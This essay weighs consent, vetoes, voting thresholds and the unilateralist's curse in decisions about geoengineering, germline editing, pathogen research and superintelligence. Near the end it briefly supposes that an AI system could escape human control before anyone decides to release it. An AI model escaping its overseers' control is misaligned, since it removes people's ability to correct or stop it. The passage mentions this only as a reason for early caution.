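The argument for waiting is strongest when refusing leaves people no worse off than before. The passer-by who refuses the surgeon walks on. But if the world rejects geoengineering, a farmer on the coast of Bangladesh still faces floods and heat from emissions he never consented to. People who fear the particles and people who fear the warming can both say that someone else is putting them at risk. The campaigners answer that warming is a reason to cut emissions, not to interfere with the climate again. Whether this helps the farmer depends on how fast other people cut their emissions.

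When both sides can appeal to consent, the default often determines the outcome. Suppose that 60 of 100 countries want to allow a technology, 40 want to forbid it, and changing international law takes 67 votes. If the law already permits the technology, the 40 cannot get a ban and development goes ahead. If the law already forbids it, the 60 cannot lift the ban, even though every government holds the same opinion as in the first case.

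Both sides have used this advantage at the United Nations Environment Assembly. Biermann and colleagues report that the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked a proposal for a cautionary assessment of geoengineering in 2019. According to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaigners, Pacific island states stopped an overly permissive resolution at a later session.

### The unilateralist's curse

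A ban does little good if one actor can ignore it, as He Jiankui ignored the rules on embryos. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this danger grows with the number of actors, even when all of them mean well. They imagine 20 nations that can each cool the planet. Nineteen decide that doing so would cause more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, which affects everyone.

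If each of *n* actors independently has a chance *p* of going ahead, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 20 actors at 5 per cent each, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The same calculation gave 63 per cent for the 100 communities in the discussion of Nozick.

Bostrom and colleagues attribute *p* to honest mistakes. Each actor estimates what the project is worth to the world, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking this harmful project for a good one. The actors' estimates are right on average, but the project goes ahead if even the most optimistic actor favours it. The chance of that is about 50 per cent with four actors and about 97 per cent with 20.

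The calculation poses a difficulty for Joy's argument as well as Postrel's, because the actors in it already share the goal of doing what is best for the world and still do something terrible.

The 64 per cent figure depends on the governments making separate mistakes. Governments read much of the same research, and if all 20 relied on a single forecast, the chance of a wrong decision would be nearer 5 per cent. Rabbits in Australia may be a better example of separate judgments. Many people could have introduced them before 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting and "a touch of home". Their descendants stripped large areas of farmland.

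Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position become less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence or set a higher threshold for going ahead. In one version of the model, each of four actors should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value to be above +1, rather than above 0. They can also defer to the group, even if they still think it is wrong. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, since tall people are no more optimistic than short ones, but a majority vote is less likely to depend on one person's mistake.

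The obvious objection is that much progress came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the objection that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that earlier societies punished dissent so heavily that some rashness was a useful correction. Neither reply shows that conformity would have done better in the past, but the past is a poor test because no past mistake killed everyone.

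### When the keenest country decides

Countries may also want different amounts of cooling, a case the economist Martin Weitzman studied in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015). Cutting emissions is expensive, so each country is tempted to be a free rider and leave the work to others. Releasing particles might cost only about $8 billion a year, so one country, which Weitzman calls a free driver, could cool the whole planet to suit itself. He assumes that the others could not easily undo the cooling, so without a rule, the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for all.

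Suppose five countries with equal populations want to cool the planet by 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 degrees. Without a rule, the planet cools by 0.8 degrees, and four countries get more cooling than they want. If every country had a veto, the first would keep the cooling at zero, and the other four would get less than they want.

Weitzman looks for the level of cooling that minimizes countries' total loss, where each country loses λ for every unit above its preferred level and 1 − λ for every unit below it. He proves that this is the level that no vote would change if an increase needs a share λ of the votes and a reduction needs 1 − λ. If too much and too little cooling are equally bad, λ is one half and the rule is simple majority voting. He suggests treating too much cooling as three times as bad as too little, so an increase would need three quarters of the votes and a reduction one quarter.

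Under that rule, the five countries settle on 0.1 degrees. Four of them (80 per cent) vote to go from zero to 0.1. Only three (60 per cent) want to go on to 0.2, which is too few, and only one (20 per cent) wants to go back to zero. If each tenth of a degree too little counts as 1 point and each tenth too much as 3, the total loss is 13 points at 0.1 degrees, 14 with no cooling, 16 at 0.2 and 78 at 0.8. In this example, forbidding geoengineering is almost as good as the best rule and far better than no rule.

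Weitzman admits that his proposal is almost certainly naive. Countries would have to obey the vote, and he assumes that they all give the two kinds of error the same weights. They would also have to choose along a single scale, but Biermann and colleagues expect disputes over where to release the particles as well as how many. Biermann and colleagues also doubt that the United States or Russia would accept one vote per country. Russia would probably be no happier with Weitzman's suggestion of weighting votes by population.

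### Risks that nobody could get permission for

A strict rule of consent would ban far more than geoengineering. As Nozick saw, it would ban driving, because a driver exposes thousands of strangers to a tiny chance of death on every trip and could never ask them all for consent.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that people's right not to be put at risk by others can be overridden if the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians, for example, put up with other people's cars but benefit from ambulances and deliveries. On this view, pathogen research could be acceptable if its cures reached the people it endangered, but would be much harder to defend if only a few rich countries received them.

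Hansson's principle seems a better account of ordinary risks than strict consent, but somebody has to judge whether the system is fair. The principle also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so Ines and Walter could both accept it and still disagree about a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 32,000.

### What vetoes and delays cost

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a veto produces the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because one actor can block a good project. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he stays there. The table below applies their model to five actors, with a harmful project worth −1, a good project worth +1 and the same random errors as before.

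| Who must approve | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three of the five | 3% | 3% |
| Four of the five | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five | 0.01% | 58% |

Some people may use a veto by honest mistake, but it also attracts people who gain from leaving things as they are. In the old Polish parliament, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and foreign powers paid deputies to do it. Under a worldwide veto, a company whose drug was about to become obsolete would need to persuade only one government to block the replacement.

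Delay can also cause deaths, as More argued. Suppose again that a technology would save 8 million lives a year. Waiting ten years would then lead to 80 million more deaths, or 1 per cent of a population of 8 billion. For Ines, who counts only people alive now, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the overall chance of extinction by more than one percentage point. Walter gives great weight to people not yet born, so a reduction of 0.001 of a percentage point is enough for him.

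Either way, the ten-year pause is justified only if the technology becomes safer in that time. It might if researchers spend the time improving containment, but if nobody studies the danger, the pause mostly postpones it. Waiting also does more harm with some technologies than with others. Many couples who might want germline editing can already test their embryos and choose one without the disease. But Weitzman knows of nothing besides geoengineering that would lower temperatures quickly in an emergency.

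### How many people should have to agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock suggested a way to choose between one actor's consent and everyone's. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they imagined a person choosing a decision rule before knowing which decisions will come up. That person faces two costs. External costs are the harm that other people's decisions may do to him, and they fall to zero when every decision needs his consent. Decision costs are the time and trouble of reaching agreement, and they rise steeply near unanimity, because the last few people can demand a high price for their votes. If *k* is the number of people who must agree, the best rule minimises

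*E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*)

where *E* is the external cost and *D* the decision cost.

For the twelve households, suppose that *D*(*k*) is *k*²/2 and *E*(*k*) is *h* × (12 − *k*), where *h* measures how badly a decision could hurt someone. Let *h* be 5 for planting the yard and 9 for storing chemicals in it.

| Households that must agree | Decision cost | Total cost, planting | Total cost, chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
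| 1 | 0.5 | 55.5 | 99.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | **47.5** | 75.5 |
| 9 | 40.5 | 55.5 | **67.5** |
| 12 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

Five of the twelve households should be enough to decide on planting, but a decision about chemicals should need nine. Buchanan and Tullock reasoned this way, so they saw nothing special about a bare majority and thought the most harmful kinds of decision should need near-unanimity. This supports a very high bar for a technology that could kill everyone. But their external costs come from what the group does, and a group can also do harm by failing to act. If somebody has already stacked leaking drums in the yard, requiring all twelve households to agree before removing them protects only the owner of the drums.

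In 1969, the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting rule makes a person least likely to oppose a proposal that passes or support one that fails. Michael Taylor proved the same year that majority rule does, provided that people vote independently and are all equally likely to support a proposal.

Suppose Anna is one of three voters, each as likely to vote yes as no. Under majority rule, she loses only when both of the others vote the opposite way, which happens a quarter of the time. If every proposal needs all three votes, no proposal she opposes can pass. But she loses whenever she votes yes (a probability of one half) and at least one of the others votes no (three quarters), which happens three eighths of the time.

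The Rae–Taylor result assumes that the two disappointments are equally bad. Suppose instead that an unwanted project is *w* times as bad as a missed one. Under majority rule, Anna has a one-in-eight chance of each, so her expected loss is (*w* + 1)/8. Under unanimity it is 3/8, whatever *w* is. She should prefer unanimity if an unwanted project is more than twice as bad as a missed one.

### Harm that nobody can undo

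Irreversible harm is the most common reason for thinking that *w* is large. A group that waits can usually go ahead next year, when it knows more, but a group that releases a self-copying organism cannot recall it. In the earlier table, requiring four approvals instead of three cuts the chance of a harmful project from 3 to 0.3 per cent but makes a good project 15 percentage points more likely to fail. If good and harmful projects are equally common, requiring the fourth approval is worthwhile when a harmful project does more than about five times as much damage as a good one does good. A project that risked extinction would easily meet that condition unless the good project also prevented a disaster on that scale.

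There is a good case for setting a higher bar for going ahead than for stopping, but it has limits. Deaths during a delay are also irreversible, and stopping can be dangerous. If particles had masked decades of warming and a quarter of the world's voters then ended the programme overnight, temperatures would rise sharply, which climate scientists call termination shock. Weitzman's low bar for reductions makes sense before a large programme begins but could be disastrous once it is running.

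Even if stopping requires little agreement, it can come too late when the danger is knowledge. A published recipe for a pathogen cannot be withdrawn by a vote, so the vote with the high threshold has to come before publication. The 2015 summit's organisers applied this reasoning to embryos by allowing scientists to edit them in the laboratory but not to start a pregnancy. The signatories of the superintelligence statement want to stop earlier, at development, which is reasonable if a system could escape control before anybody decided to release it.

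### Who could declare a consensus

"Broad societal consensus" is much harder to check for than a three-quarters vote, which anyone can verify. Baylis, who supports requiring such consensus, asked how people would recognize it.

In *Human Genome Editing* (2019), Baylis quotes the law professor Alta Charo, who helped to organise the second summit, calling a global consensus "simply impossible". Charo asked whether anyone meant to establish it by majority, polling or voting. The bioethicist Carolyn Riley Chapman agrees that it can't be achieved in The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’*. She expects people to keep disagreeing about the moral status of embryos, and even supporters of editing to disagree about which diseases are serious enough to justify it.

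Baylis replied to her at The Hastings Center that societies have reached such a consensus before, for instance to ban the cloning of babies and to bar scientists from growing human embryos for more than 14 days. Baylis also expected any consensus to be fragile. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research.

Baylis argues that consensus does not require everyone to agree. Quakers can act when some members still have doubts but recognise where the meeting as a whole is heading. In a Navajo practice she mentions, discussion can end when the opponents no longer think their case is worth pressing. These are sensible tests for people who know one another and have heard the arguments. But billions of people may be silent about germline editing either because they accept it or because they have never heard of it,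 so their silence doesn't show that they agree.

Baylis accepts that somebody would eventually have to argue that a consensus exists, and whoever does is likely to have an interest in the answer. Soon after the second summit, the heads of the American and Chinese academies called for a broad *scientific* consensus on how to proceed. Baylis thinks scientists may have disliked the original condition because it meant sharing the decision with everyone else. The superintelligence statement has the same weakness, since many of the people who know most about superintelligence work for companies trying to build it. The statement also doesn't specify how much public support would be "strong".

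Such a condition works as a permanent ban if nobody has the authority to declare it met, even for signatories who thought they were asking for a temporary one. Giving a body that authority requires people who disagree about the technology to agree at least on who sits on it. They could make the condition easier to check by replacing "consensus" with a voting threshold, such as three quarters of governments representing three quarters of the world's population, but each side would then push for the threshold that suited it. Weitzman would therefore have governments set the threshold long before anyone is ready to use the technology, while they still do not know which side of the vote they will be on.
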